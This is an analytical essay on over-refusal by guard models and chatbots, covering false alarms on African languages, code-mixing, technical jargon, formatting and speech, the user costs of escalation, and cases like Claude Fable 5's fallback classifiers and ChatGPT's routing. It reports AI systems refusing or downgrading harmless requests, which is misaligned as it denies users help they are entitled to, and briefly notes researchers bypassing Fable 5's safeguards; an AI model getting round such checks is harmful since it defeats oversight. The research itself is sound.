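Guard models vary more than chatbots do. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests them in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. A language model wrote scenarios set in the countries where people speak these languages, and native speakers checked that the scenarios were realistic. The model then wrote two harmless prompts and two harmful ones for each scenario, and three native speakers labelled every prompt as safe or unsafe. Because the harmless and harmful prompts share a language and a setting, a guard model can't do well by reacting only to the language or setting.

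Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1% or less on F1, a measure that combines how often a classifier's labels are right with the share of cases of each kind it finds. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, random guessing would score about 50%. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while the others tended to flag harmless prompts. Among general-purpose open models, the worst classifiers overall usually flagged harmless prompts most often. Commercial models from the large developers made far fewer errors of both kinds.

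An open model can do the task. A 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that researchers had adapted to African languages scored 90.6% on average, and a smaller adapted version did slightly better in the African languages than in English. These results suggest that the prompts were clear enough and that the other models lacked exposure to these languages.

Chance and Chang found that WildGuard flagged every reclaimed slur in their English posts, so the same classifier is too strict with one kind of unusual language and too lenient with another. This makes sense if WildGuard reacts to words it recognizes, because it recognizes English slurs very well and much less Wolof or Twi. It is hard to explain if WildGuard flags whatever is unfamiliar.

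Azime and colleagues also found many cases of what they call incidental non-assistance in chatbots' answers to the prompts, where the user gets no help only because the answer is garbled, incomplete or beside the point. A judge model scored the linguistic quality of the answers from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 99.0 in English to 86.2 in the African languages, and that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74.1 to 8.4. Anyone who checked only whether the chatbot had helped with a harmful request would mistake Llama's poor answers for caution. When the request is harmless, the same failure looks like an unjustified refusal. Fixing it requires improving the model's Wolof or Twi, because a more lenient safety policy would change nothing.

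### Why unfamiliar language can raise or lower refusal

Two imaginary filters show how the same unfamiliar language can produce opposite results. The first has a list of words associated with danger, adds points for each one in a message, and blocks any message that scores above five. "How do I kill a child process?" gets three points each for "kill" and "child", so the filter blocks it. The same question written entirely in Swahili contains none of the listed words, so it scores zero and passes, as does every harmful message in Swahili.

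The second filter gives every message a starting score of six and subtracts points for signs that it is harmless, such as words about software, cooking or homework. It lets the English question through because it contains the word "process". It detects no such signs in Swahili, so it blocks the Swahili version and every other message in Swahili.

Classifiers learn thousands of cues for harmful and harmless text, mostly from English. When a text contains few cues they recognise, the result depends mainly on the classifier's default. This would explain why some guard models missed harm in African languages while others flagged harmless prompts. African American English is a separate case because it shares most of its vocabulary with standard English. A toxicity classifier recognises many cues in it, and has learned to treat some features of the dialect as signs of danger.

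A novelty detector resembles the second filter by design, because its score falls only when the input is more familiar. The MOOD test is consistent with this, since a guard model flagged no harmless Swahili until Feng's team added a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance.

There is some direct evidence that models' responses to danger depend on English. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside several models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Earlier research had found that refusal in such models corresponds to a direction in their internal representations, and that a message further along this direction is more likely to meet a refusal. The team estimated the direction by subtracting one average from another:

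*r*(English) = average of harmful English prompts − average of harmless English prompts

They did the same for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and calculated how much of the English signal remained in each language *L*:

retained signal = [*r*(English) · *r*(*L*)] ÷ [*r*(English) · *r*(English)] × 100%

A score of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in the other language stand out from harmless ones along this direction as much as they do in English. Nearly every combination of model and language scored below 10%. Because the models could separate harmful from harmless prompts well in English, the team concludes that the distinction exists but doesn't carry over to other languages.

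This measure shows that harmful and harmless prompts are hard to tell apart, but not which mistake a model will make. A model would refuse nearly everything in Hausa if all Hausa text, harmful and harmless, lay far along the refusal direction, and almost nothing if it all lay at the other end. The retained signal would be the same in both cases, because subtracting the average of the harmless prompts removes the position of the language as a whole. Oppong and colleagues also measured internal representations, not answers. The larger chatbots in TukaBench kept about four fifths of their refusals of harmful prompts when the language changed, so their English safety training must carry over much better than it does in these small models.

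### Requests that mix languages

The brother's question about rice mixes Hindi with English, and none of these tests covers harmless requests of that kind. For each of six African languages, TukaBench includes 343 prompts that switch between that language and English within a sentence, but all of them are harmful. Each AfriGuard prompt is in either English or an African language.

When Akinode and colleagues replaced harmful prompts written purely in African languages with mixed-language versions, deflection fell on average, and in one model it fell from 29% to 14%, presumably because the English words helped the models understand the request. The rate of harmful answers did not change consistently, because some models refused when they understood the request better, while others complied.

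Including English words in a harmless request should reduce deflection, but those words may also trigger the same refusals as they do in English. Programmers in Lagos and Nairobi use English technical terms, so a question in Yoruba or Swahili about stopping a program may still contain the words "kill" and "child process". A model could then refuse the mixed version more often than one entirely in Yoruba. An ordinary chatbot would probably answer a question about rice that contains "cooked rice" and "fridge", because filters are unlikely to flag those words as dangerous.

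Akinode's team could test this with little extra work. They already have the 100 harmless prompts in English and in each African language, and a procedure for mixing the two: a language model drafts the mixed version and native speakers correct it. Running all three versions through the same chatbots would show whether they refuse harmless requests more often when the languages are mixed, and whether the English words cause the refusals.

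## Specialist vocabulary and unusual formatting

Specialists who write in standard English also trigger false alarms. A filter may flag a technical request because its words are rare or sound dangerous, or because its subject has both harmless and harmful uses.

| Reason for the flag | Programming | Medicine | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | "How do I flatten a nested monad?" | "Is pes anserine bursitis worse on stairs?" | "Is the notochord a synapomorphy of chordates?" |
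| Dangerous-sounding words | "How do I nuke my local branch?" | "Will the dentist kill the nerve before fitting a crown?" | "How do natural killer cells attack a tumour?" |
| Subject with harmful uses | "Write an exploit for this flaw in my company's server." | "How much insulin would be fatal?" | "Which mutations would let this virus infect a new host?" |

The translation test, which restates a request in plain words, separates these cases. Nuking a local branch means deleting one's own copy of some code, and dentists kill nerves during root canals. Neither is worrying once restated, so escalating such a request because its words are rare or sound dangerous is unjustified. But a question about a fatal dose of insulin is still about a fatal dose no matter how the person words it. The person may be a nurse or a crime novelist, which would make the flag a false alarm, but the subject still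 gave a reason for caution.

Rare words can lead a model to refuse a harmless request. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026) tested small language models that convert pizza orders into structured data and refuse anything that doesn't look like an order. Versions built on Qwen refused 2.1% to 5.4% of genuine orders. At least 96% of the refused orders contained a word missing from the training data, compared with 81% of the orders the models answered. An unknown word therefore made refusal at least five times as likely, though the models still answered most orders that contained one. One version also refused 6.1% of orders with a greeting, "please" or "thanks", compared with 2.6% of the others.

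Specialists who state their profession when asking about a subject with harmful uses can make small models more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added a preface about the user's legal role to otherwise identical requests, and refusals rose. In some models, the phrasing of the preface also mattered. On one set of 200 requests, the open model Apertus refused 34 with one version of the lawyer's preface and 57 with another, while Llama refused 11 with one and 12 with the other.

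### Claude Fable 5's classifiers

The best-documented case of a system flagging technical subjects is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Separate classifiers check each request before the model answers. According to Anthropic's launch post, they look for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities to train a competitor. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests went to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, which is older and less capable. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that flagged requests sent through the programming interface were refused unless the developer had set up a fallback.

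These classifiers target subjects and are not novelty detectors. A small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, shows the difference. Before Anthropic revised the biology classifier in August, the tester gave Fable 5 fifteen multiple-choice exam questions in each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| School biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
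| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| School mathematics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. Fable 5 blocked a school question about natural selection in giraffes but allowed the econometrics questions, even though a detector of rare wording would probably score econometrics terms like "heteroskedasticity" as more unusual. The gap between school biology and virology is less informative, because with so few questions it could easily be chance.

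Anthropic said at launch that the classifiers triggered, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure includes correct flags, and most sessions have nothing to do with the flagged subjects, so it is not a false positive rate. If 4% of sessions involved biology and every one triggered a fallback, the average could still be below 5%.

Users immediately complained that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was refusing harmless requests. Claburn (2026) reported in The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that one user couldn't get help with a résumé for an "application security architect", and that an immunologist had found the word "cancer" flagged. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) also found that basic questions about cancer triggered a fallback. A security researcher quoted in *Cybersecurity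 researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026) complained that the model rejected even a request to read a blog post. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" caused a downgrade one day but got a normal answer soon after.

Mike Famulare, a disease modeller at the Gates Foundation, reported that his sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 even when he typed only "hello!" According to *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), an account by the software vendor Hyrax, Famulare concluded that the classifier was reacting to hidden text that his coding tool sent with every message. The text included the names of connected data sources, one of which contained the phrase "Global Burden of Disease". His explanation is plausible because Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your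 conversation with Fable models* says that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results.

These false alarms have different causes. The résumé and the greeting seem to have been escalated spuriously because a job title or a database name sounded like a dangerous subject. The questions about giraffes and protein contained no rare or alarming words. Rewording them would not have helped, because Anthropic had chosen to cover nearly all of biology.

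### Why Anthropic accepted false alarms

Anthropic expected its classifiers to flag some harmless requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless, so a request must look clearly safe to get through. The margin catches more harmful requests. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only requests within the margin.

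In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says its other reason was that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The company adds that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

The argument is strong when the possible harm is very large. Suppose moving a harmless request to another model does one unit of harm, and helping someone build a biological weapon does ten million. If moving the request would prevent that help, it is worth doing whenever the chance of misuse is above one in ten million. But moving a request prevents harm only if Fable 5 would give more dangerous help than the fallback model. Opus 4.8 can explain natural selection in giraffes well, so sending it that question prevents no harm. Anthropic's argument therefore justifies flagging such questions only as a temporary drawback of releasing the model early.

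Another of Fable 5's safeguards shows why visible filters may need to cover a broader range of requests. At launch, Anthropic planned to secretly weaken the model's answers to users who seemed to be developing advanced AI. After protests, it agreed to make the safeguard visible. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas an invisible one can target requests more narrowly and cause very few false positives. It nonetheless called the secrecy "the wrong tradeoff".

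### The July and August revisions

On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model and restored it on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company didn't publish how much more often. *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reports complaints on Reddit that the filters were blocking many programming tasks, though a rate can't be calculated from complaints.

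Anthropic itself reported that the technique had exposed little danger. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit that Fable 5 had written. The wider margin that caused the extra false alarms therefore had little direct benefit, although it may also stop techniques that nobody has reported yet.

The biology classifier changed in the opposite direction. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for which content to block, consulted experts, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Anthropic said users would see far fewer fallbacks when asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Fable 5 continued to send questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic considers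 those subjects dual-use, meaning they can be used for both good and harm.

The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, not just false alarms. If the old classifier moved 100 requests, the new one would move about 15. Anthropic reports that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If so, most of the 85 that now get through were harmless, so most of the original flags were false alarms. But the company published no detection rates for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the new classifier also misses dangerous requests more often.

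By September 2026, Anthropic listed biology, but not cybersecurity, among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. The company still tells users of the Fable models on its help page to expect high fallback rates on routine security work.

A prompt's layout can trigger one current refusal rule. Developers often ask a model to fill in a field labelled "reasoning" before it answers, so that they can see how it reached its conclusion. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that such a field can cause a refusal, because it resembles an attempt to extract the model's private reasoning. A template that asks for reasoning about how long rice keeps could trigger the same rule. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for these refusals, so the developer has to change the template.

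### Spelling, capitals and keyboard layout

The clearest evidence on formatting comes from tests that change how a harmless request looks but keep its meaning. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports such a test on a small guard model for Russian and English. The researchers took 450 harmless Russian requests on subjects close to harmful ones, such as pharmacology, which is close to illegal drugs, and altered each request in eight ways. The changes included using all capitals, all lower case or random capitals, inserting or replacing symbols, replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones, and making the wording informal.

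The remaining change imitated the common mistake of typing Russian with the keyboard set to English, which turns the greeting "привет" into "ghbdtn". The guard model flagged 5.3% of the original requests and 26.2% of those in the wrong keyboard layout. The average was 13.9% across all eight changes and about 12% across the other seven.

Other guard models reacted very differently to the same kinds of change:

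| Guard model | Harmless requests flagged, ordinary text | Harmless requests flagged, altered text |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 3% | 5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2% | 8% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 2% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 7% | 24% |

The ordinary text in this comparison includes thousands of easier requests that the team didn't alter, so the table overstates the effect of the changes. This is why HiveTraceGuard-Pro's false alarm rate on ordinary text is 2% here but 5.3% in the matched test. However, all the guards classified the same altered requests, and their false alarm rates ranged from 3% to 24%. Unusual formatting therefore doesn't have to cause many false alarms, although the guard with the lowest rate missed more of the harmful requests when they were altered.

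Oblakov and colleagues trained their model on altered examples of both harmless and harmful text so that it wouldn't learn to treat strange spelling as a sign of harm, but this only partly worked. Over several rounds of training, changes that helped the model catch disguised harmful requests repeatedly made it flag more disguised harmless ones, or changes that reduced these false alarms made it miss more harmful requests. The model's built-in instructions also list disguising a request as a kind of attack, and a typo may look like a disguise. All the rounds used the same small model, so the team couldn't tell whether a larger one would avoid the trade-off.

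Milder changes have much smaller effects. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested 15 configurations of guards that check the actions of AI agents. In 14 of them, typos changed the false positive rate by at most 1.3 percentage points, and casual wording by at most 2.5. The exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose false positive rate fell by 3 to 6 points under every kind of rewording. Typos may have a much smaller effect than the wrong keyboard layout because they leave most words recognisable, while the wrong layout garbles nearly all of them.

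Markup and code can matter more than spelling. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that removing markup from software documentation cut one detector's false positive rate from 24.6% to 5.6%. In *ToolRosetta* (2026), rewriting harmless agent actions as shell commands instead of JSON, a common data format, raised one guard's false positive rate from 7.8% to 29%. Both tests used text that agents read or produce, so they don't show how a chatbot would respond when a person pastes a web page into a question.

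### Speech and communication devices

None of these formatting tests covers emoji, dictated messages or text from the devices that some disabled people use to communicate. The nearest evidence concerns people with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or hard to follow. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) asked models to transcribe recordings of their speech. Google's Gemma 4 12B refused 2.4% of the time when it received only the recording. When the prompt also described the speaker's condition, it refused about 24% of the time overall and 52% of the time when the recording was a command to a digital assistant. The model treated the recorded command as an instruction to itself and declined to follow it. The clinical description, which was meant to help, caused most of these refusals, not the sound of the speech.

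Dictation might also remove information that shows a request is harmless. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests spoken requests that sound harmful until the listener hears background noise that reveals an innocent setting. A transcript would leave out that noise.

A direct test of escalation would collect a few hundred harmless requests, each in several forms: standard text, capitals, ordinary typos, emoji, pasted markup, dictation and output from communication devices. People who use these forms should produce them, because random symbols imitate real writing poorly. For example, someone who selects words on a symbol board might produce "pill white two today OK" to ask whether it's all right to take two white pills today. Another person who knows the device should confirm that this means the same as the standard text. The test should also include harmful requests in every form, as AfriGuard did in every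 language.

The researchers would then send every version through the same system and record separately whether it escalated, refused, deflected or asked for clarification. They would need to keep the instruction about how to answer fixed, because *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models refused more when a prompt didn't force them to choose an answer. People should also check the replies, because the automatic detector in *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of emotionally worded requests, counts a reply as a refusal if it opens with an apology and then answers, and can miss a sympathetic reply that never addresses the question.

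Each request appears in every form, so researchers should count how many verdicts change between forms. Suppose that capitals make a system newly escalate 4% of harmless requests and newly accept 1%. The researchers would need about 430 requests for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They should also run the standard version twice, since some systems give different verdicts on identical text.

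## What a false alarm costs the user

Spurious escalation can harm the user if the delays are long or frequent, or if the slow path's more careful reasoning doesn't correct the trigger's mistake. If it does correct the mistake, the brother should get his answer about rice only a few seconds late.

### Four paths for a flagged request

If the system flags the brother's question, it can reason for longer, pass the question to a different model, send it to a person, or refuse to answer.

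Longer reasoning takes more time because a model writes its reasoning one token after another. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that the small model Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 11,394 tokens for hard competition maths problems with its thinking mode on, and 4,062 with it off. At 100 tokens a second, the difference is over a minute. The wait was worthwhile there, because accuracy rose from 24% to 63%. But even on maths and science questions, six models tested for *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) did an average of 64% of their thinking after accuracy had peaked. A question about rice needs very little reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened two of ChatGPT's thinking settings in January 2026 because users preferred faster responses.

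A false alarm may switch the user to a model that responds quickly but is less capable, as with Claude Fable 5's fallback, or to one with a different manner. Almost any model can answer the rice question, but the switch is more likely to hurt someone halfway through a long programming task.

Human review can take so long that the brother has already eaten the rice or thrown it away. The reviewer also has to read mixed Hindi and English, and the brother may not want a stranger to read his messages. Reviewers don't always agree, either. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians rating ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations agreed 71% to 77% of the time, though requests about rice should be much easier to judge.

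A refusal doesn't keep the brother waiting, but he has to start again. He could rewrite his question in English if he guesses that the wording was the problem, but he has no reason to guess that if the model cites only safety when it refuses.

### Expected cost

The expected cost of escalation for each message is

expected cost = *f* × (*v* × *d* + *m* + *q* × *L*)

Here *f* is the probability that the system flags the message, *d* is the added delay in seconds, *v* is the value of a second of the user's time, and *m* is the added price. The term *q* is how much more likely the slow path is than the fast one to refuse or answer badly, and *L* is the user's loss from a refusal or bad answer.

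Suppose the brother values his time at $3.60 an hour, or 0.1 cents a second, and would need ten minutes to find the answer elsewhere, so *L* is 60 cents. Suppose also that the fast component would always have answered correctly. Longer reasoning adds 2,000 tokens, which take 20 seconds at 100 tokens a second and cost 1 cent at $5 per million. With some equally invented figures for the other paths, one flag costs him:

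| Path | Added delay | Added price | Chance of no useful answer | Cost of one flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | 20 seconds | 1 cent | 5% | 6 cents |
| Different model | 5 seconds | None | 10% | 6.5 cents |
| Human review | 10 minutes | None | 0% | 60 cents |
| Refusal | None | None | 100% | 60 cents |

Human review is as bad for the brother as a refusal here, even though the reviewer always approves the request, because waiting ten minutes for the review is as bad as searching for ten minutes after a refusal. Review would be less of a burden if he did something else while he waited.

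Suppose he and his sister each send 500 ordinary messages a month, and every flag leads to longer reasoning. The system flags 1% of her messages and 50% of his. Her five flags cost her 30 cents, including less than two minutes of waiting. His 250 flags cost him $15, including 83 minutes of waiting and 12 or 13 requests that end without a useful answer. If the system refused flagged messages instead, the monthly cost would be $3 for her and $150 for him. The defence is reasonable for the sister, but the same delay is a serious nuisance to someone whose messages the system flags half the time.

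Escalation can also benefit the user, since *q* is negative when the slow path answers better than the fast one. With these figures, the delay and price of longer reasoning come to 3 cents, so the slow path must lower the chance of a bad answer by at least 5 percentage points (3 ÷ 60) to make up for them. If the fast component gets the rice question wrong less than 5% of the time, the slow path can't improve on it by that much.

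There is more to gain where the fast component often misunderstands, as some models do in Yoruba or Nigerian Pidgin. A stronger model isn't always more helpful, though. In the TukaBench tests, GPT-5.2 deflected fewer harmless prompts in African languages than GPT-4o but refused so many more that it helped less overall.

### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

ChatGPT has used escalation to a reasoning model on a very large scale. In late September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that looked for emotionally sensitive messages and switched them to a different model. The router responded to a message's subject rather than to unfamiliar language, so its mistakes aren't strictly spurious escalations, but they show how users react to extra care they think they don't need.

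OpenAI introduced the router after several incidents in which ChatGPT had gone along with users' delusions. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, reported that the company was also facing a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenage boy. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that sensitive and emotional topics might go to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle them with extra care. The system decided separately for each message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, OpenAI had first described the plan as a safeguard for "acute distress", a much narrower category than sensitive and emotional topics.

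Many paying users objected to the router. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn it off and often couldn't tell when it had switched models. A petition with 3,850 supporters, *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT* (2025), asked for an opt-out and notice of every switch. When OpenAI later took questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1, users said that romantic language, violence in Dungeons & Dragons games and complaints about work had triggered the router. Some had chosen GPT-4o but received answers marked as from a small reasoning model. The Decoder cautioned that people on that forum are more engaged and technical than most ChatGPT users.

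These complaints can't show how often the router made mistakes. People whose messages it handled well had little reason to post, and a message that seems harmless on its own may have followed an alarming one.

In a footnote to the October 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its detection of such conversations produces false alarms, and explained that it has to tolerate some to find a useful share of the real cases because these are so rare. It estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a detector caught 90% of those messages and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others, then out of 100,000 messages it would flag 45 correctly and about 500 by mistake, so roughly 11 in 12 flags would be false alarms. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that its mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without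 mental health problems, in a post quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*. He was referring to the restrictions in general, not only the router.

Accepting many false alarms is easier to justify for suicidal messages than for rice, because missing one may lead to a death, while an unnecessary switch to the second model usually gives the user one irritating answer. This holds only if the second model handles distress better than the first.

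On October 3, within a week of the first tests, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, so that people would get help sooner. It had updated the model to respond better to distress and now judged it as good as GPT-5 Thinking on these messages, so it considered the extra reasoning unnecessary. The change shortened the delay, but a GPT-4o user who complained about work could still get an answer from another model. The later Reddit complaints also suggest that some messages still went to a reasoning model.

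OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users can no longer ask to stay with it. In March, OpenAI said an update to its fast model would reduce unnecessary caveats and dead ends. Free users and those on the cheapest plan had already lost the general router, which chose a model to suit each question, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

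A change in May 2026 could make some false alarms last longer. ChatGPT can now keep "safety summaries", short notes about signs of serious risk in one conversation that may affect its answers in another. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the notes as narrow and temporary. In the company's tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without them. This result doesn't show how a mistaken note affects a user, though it is reassuring about the average user. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain errors. If a note wrongly records a novelist's plot as a personal plan, ChatGPT could still be cautious with the novelist in the next conversation.

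### Whether reasoning clears harmless requests

Reasoning does sometimes correct a mistaken refusal. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave five older chatbots the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from XSTest and asked each model either to answer directly or to think about the request first. Thinking first raised the share of prompts answered from 86% to 94% for Llama 3 8B and from 52% to 68% for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. All five models still answered at most 2% of the harmful prompts.

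A general instruction to think may not be enough to prevent needless refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of models from four families, and needless refusals became slightly less common in some cases and slightly more common in others. The kind of refusals the models were trained on had a larger effect.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) is the most direct test of newer models. The researchers gave four open reasoning models 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, generated 32 answers to each with thinking on and 32 with it off, and compared the majority verdicts. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, 70% to 97% of the verdicts were the same in both modes. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning became more willing to answer both harmless and harmful prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B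 became more likely to refuse both, so no model improved on both kinds of prompt.

A user with a harmless request would therefore benefit from the model thinking before it answers, in three of the four models. But this is because thinking makes those models more likely to answer requests in general, not better at judging which requests are safe. A developer who noticed the extra harmful answers might well reverse the change.

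The models also seem to settle on a verdict early. Ri and colleagues cut each piece of reasoning off after its first fifth and had the model answer eight times from that point. They measured disagreement among the answers as

4 × *r* × (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the share of refusals. The score is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. It averaged less than 0.2 in every model, roughly what one dissenting answer in 20 would produce. The reasoning often appeared to change sides after that, with a sentence in favour of refusing followed by one in favour of helping. About 74% of these reversals came when the outcome was already all but certain.

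*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) seems to contradict this finding. It generated up to 25 answers to each of 1,946 prompts and found that the verdicts varied much less when the chain of reasoning was fixed than when only the prompt was, so the prompt alone doesn't decide the outcome. Both findings can be true if the first few sentences of reasoning can go either way and the rest follows from them. In that case, the outcome for a flagged user depends more on chance than on a fresh review of the request.

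Reasoning may change commercial models even less. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared reasoning and standard modes in four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and found that the rate of open non-compliance differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. That rate includes justified non-compliance as well as mistaken non-compliance, so increases and decreases could partly cancel out. With reasoning, one model, Qwen3-32B, gave fewer bare refusals and more ethical explanations, and the share of its refusals that included moral advice rose from 48% to 61%. A user whose harmless request is refused may find moral advice worse than a plain "no".

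The slow path's instructions can matter more than whether it reasons. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) added a safety-oriented instruction to reasoning models and tested them on 100 harmless but sensitive questions at three context lengths. GPT-5.2's rate of complete refusal rose from 2.3% to 13.3%, and GPT-OSS-20B's from 4.7% to 11.7%. As intended, the instruction also made the models better at catching harmful requests spread across a long text. A designer who sends flagged messages to a model with strict instructions should expect a similar tradeoff.

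A test in *Trust the Typical*, by Ganguly and colleagues, suggests that a written safety analysis can make a request look less safe. They had GPT-OSS-20B analyse each prompt from OR-Bench, put the analysis before the prompt, and scored the combined text with their novelty detector, T3. The reported false positive rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7% in one version of T3 and from 25.2% to 41.0% in the other. They suggest that the explicit safety labels in the analysis moved borderline but harmless prompts closer to harmful ones.

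This is only indirect evidence about deliberation. The model that wrote the analysis never decided whether to answer, and the detector measured where the longer text lay among its examples without assessing its argument. An analysis that concluded "this mentions poison but is harmless" could look unusual simply because it discussed poison. The percentages, like T3's other published rates, almost certainly count missed harmful prompts, not false alarms. Whichever they count, the analysis made the detector worse, lowering its AUROC from 0.911 to 0.859 in one version and from 0.934 to 0.858 in the other. It helped in some other languages, raising one version's AUROC on Spanish prompts from 0.952 to 0.982.

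By this formula, the defence of spurious escalation holds for only some slow paths. If thinking lowers the chance of a needless refusal by 8 points, as it did for Llama 3 8B, escalation saves the user 1.8 cents per flag after subtracting 3 cents for delay and price. If strict instructions raise that chance by 11 points, as they did for GPT-5.2, each flag costs the user 9.6 cents.

Most of the harmless prompts in these tests sound dangerous or touch on sensitive subjects, but the brother's question about rice does neither. A reasoning model that reads Hindi would probably translate it, find nothing wrong and answer. The more likely danger is that the slow path treats the flag itself as evidence against him, which could lead it to ask about his motives. Researchers could test this by sending the same harmless requests to a reasoning model with and without a note that a monitor had flagged them.

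### Languages that need more tokens

Some users pay more for every message, flagged or not, because their language splits into more tokens. Many tokenizers start from bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, while a character in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, takes three. The tokenizer then merges sequences that were common in its training text, so a frequent English word often becomes a single token, while a rarer Amharic or Yoruba word stays in several pieces. Larger multilingual vocabularies narrow the gap, so the extra cost depends on the model as well as the language.

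Developers usually pay by the token, and models write token by token, so a language that needs *k* times as many tokens as English multiplies both the price and the time:

added delay = *k* × *n* ÷ *s*

added price = *k* × *n* × *p*

where *n* is the number of reasoning tokens that English would need, *s* is the number the model writes per second and *p* is the price of each. On a flat subscription the user may not see the extra price, but still waits longer.

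Suppose the brother writes entirely in a language where *k* is 2, and the model reasons in that language too. The 2,000 extra tokens become 4,000, which take 40 seconds and cost 2 cents. With the same 5% chance of failure, each flag costs 9 cents instead of 6. His 250 flags cost $22.50 a month, 75 times his sister's 30 cents, because he gets 50 times as many flags and each costs 1.5 times as much. If the model reasons in English whatever the user's language, most of this extra cost disappears, because the language then raises the token count mainly in the question and the answer.

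Shorter reasoning would also help. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained guard models to write an explanation before judging whether a message was harmful. Models trained on single sentences of about 15 tokens did as well on standard safety tests as models trained on explanations of about 300, with an average F1 score of 0.841 for both. Full-length explanations worked better when the guard had to apply an unfamiliar policy (0.878 against 0.854). F1 combines false alarms with missed harm, so it's unclear from these scores whether the short version flags more harmless messages. In a language that doubles the token count, the long explanation would take 6 seconds at 100 tokens a second and the short one 0.3 seconds. If the slow path made this brief check and then returned harmless messages to the fast model, it would delay the brother very little, even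 if the system flagged half of what he wrote.

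## Unequal false alarm rates and the case that they are unfair

The brother's 250 false alarms a month burden him far more than his sister's five burden her. That alone doesn't make the system unfair to him, because people bear unequal burdens for many acceptable reasons. Whether this gap is acceptable depends on what causes it and whether his way of writing gives the developer any reason to treat him differently.

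### Why minorities become outliers

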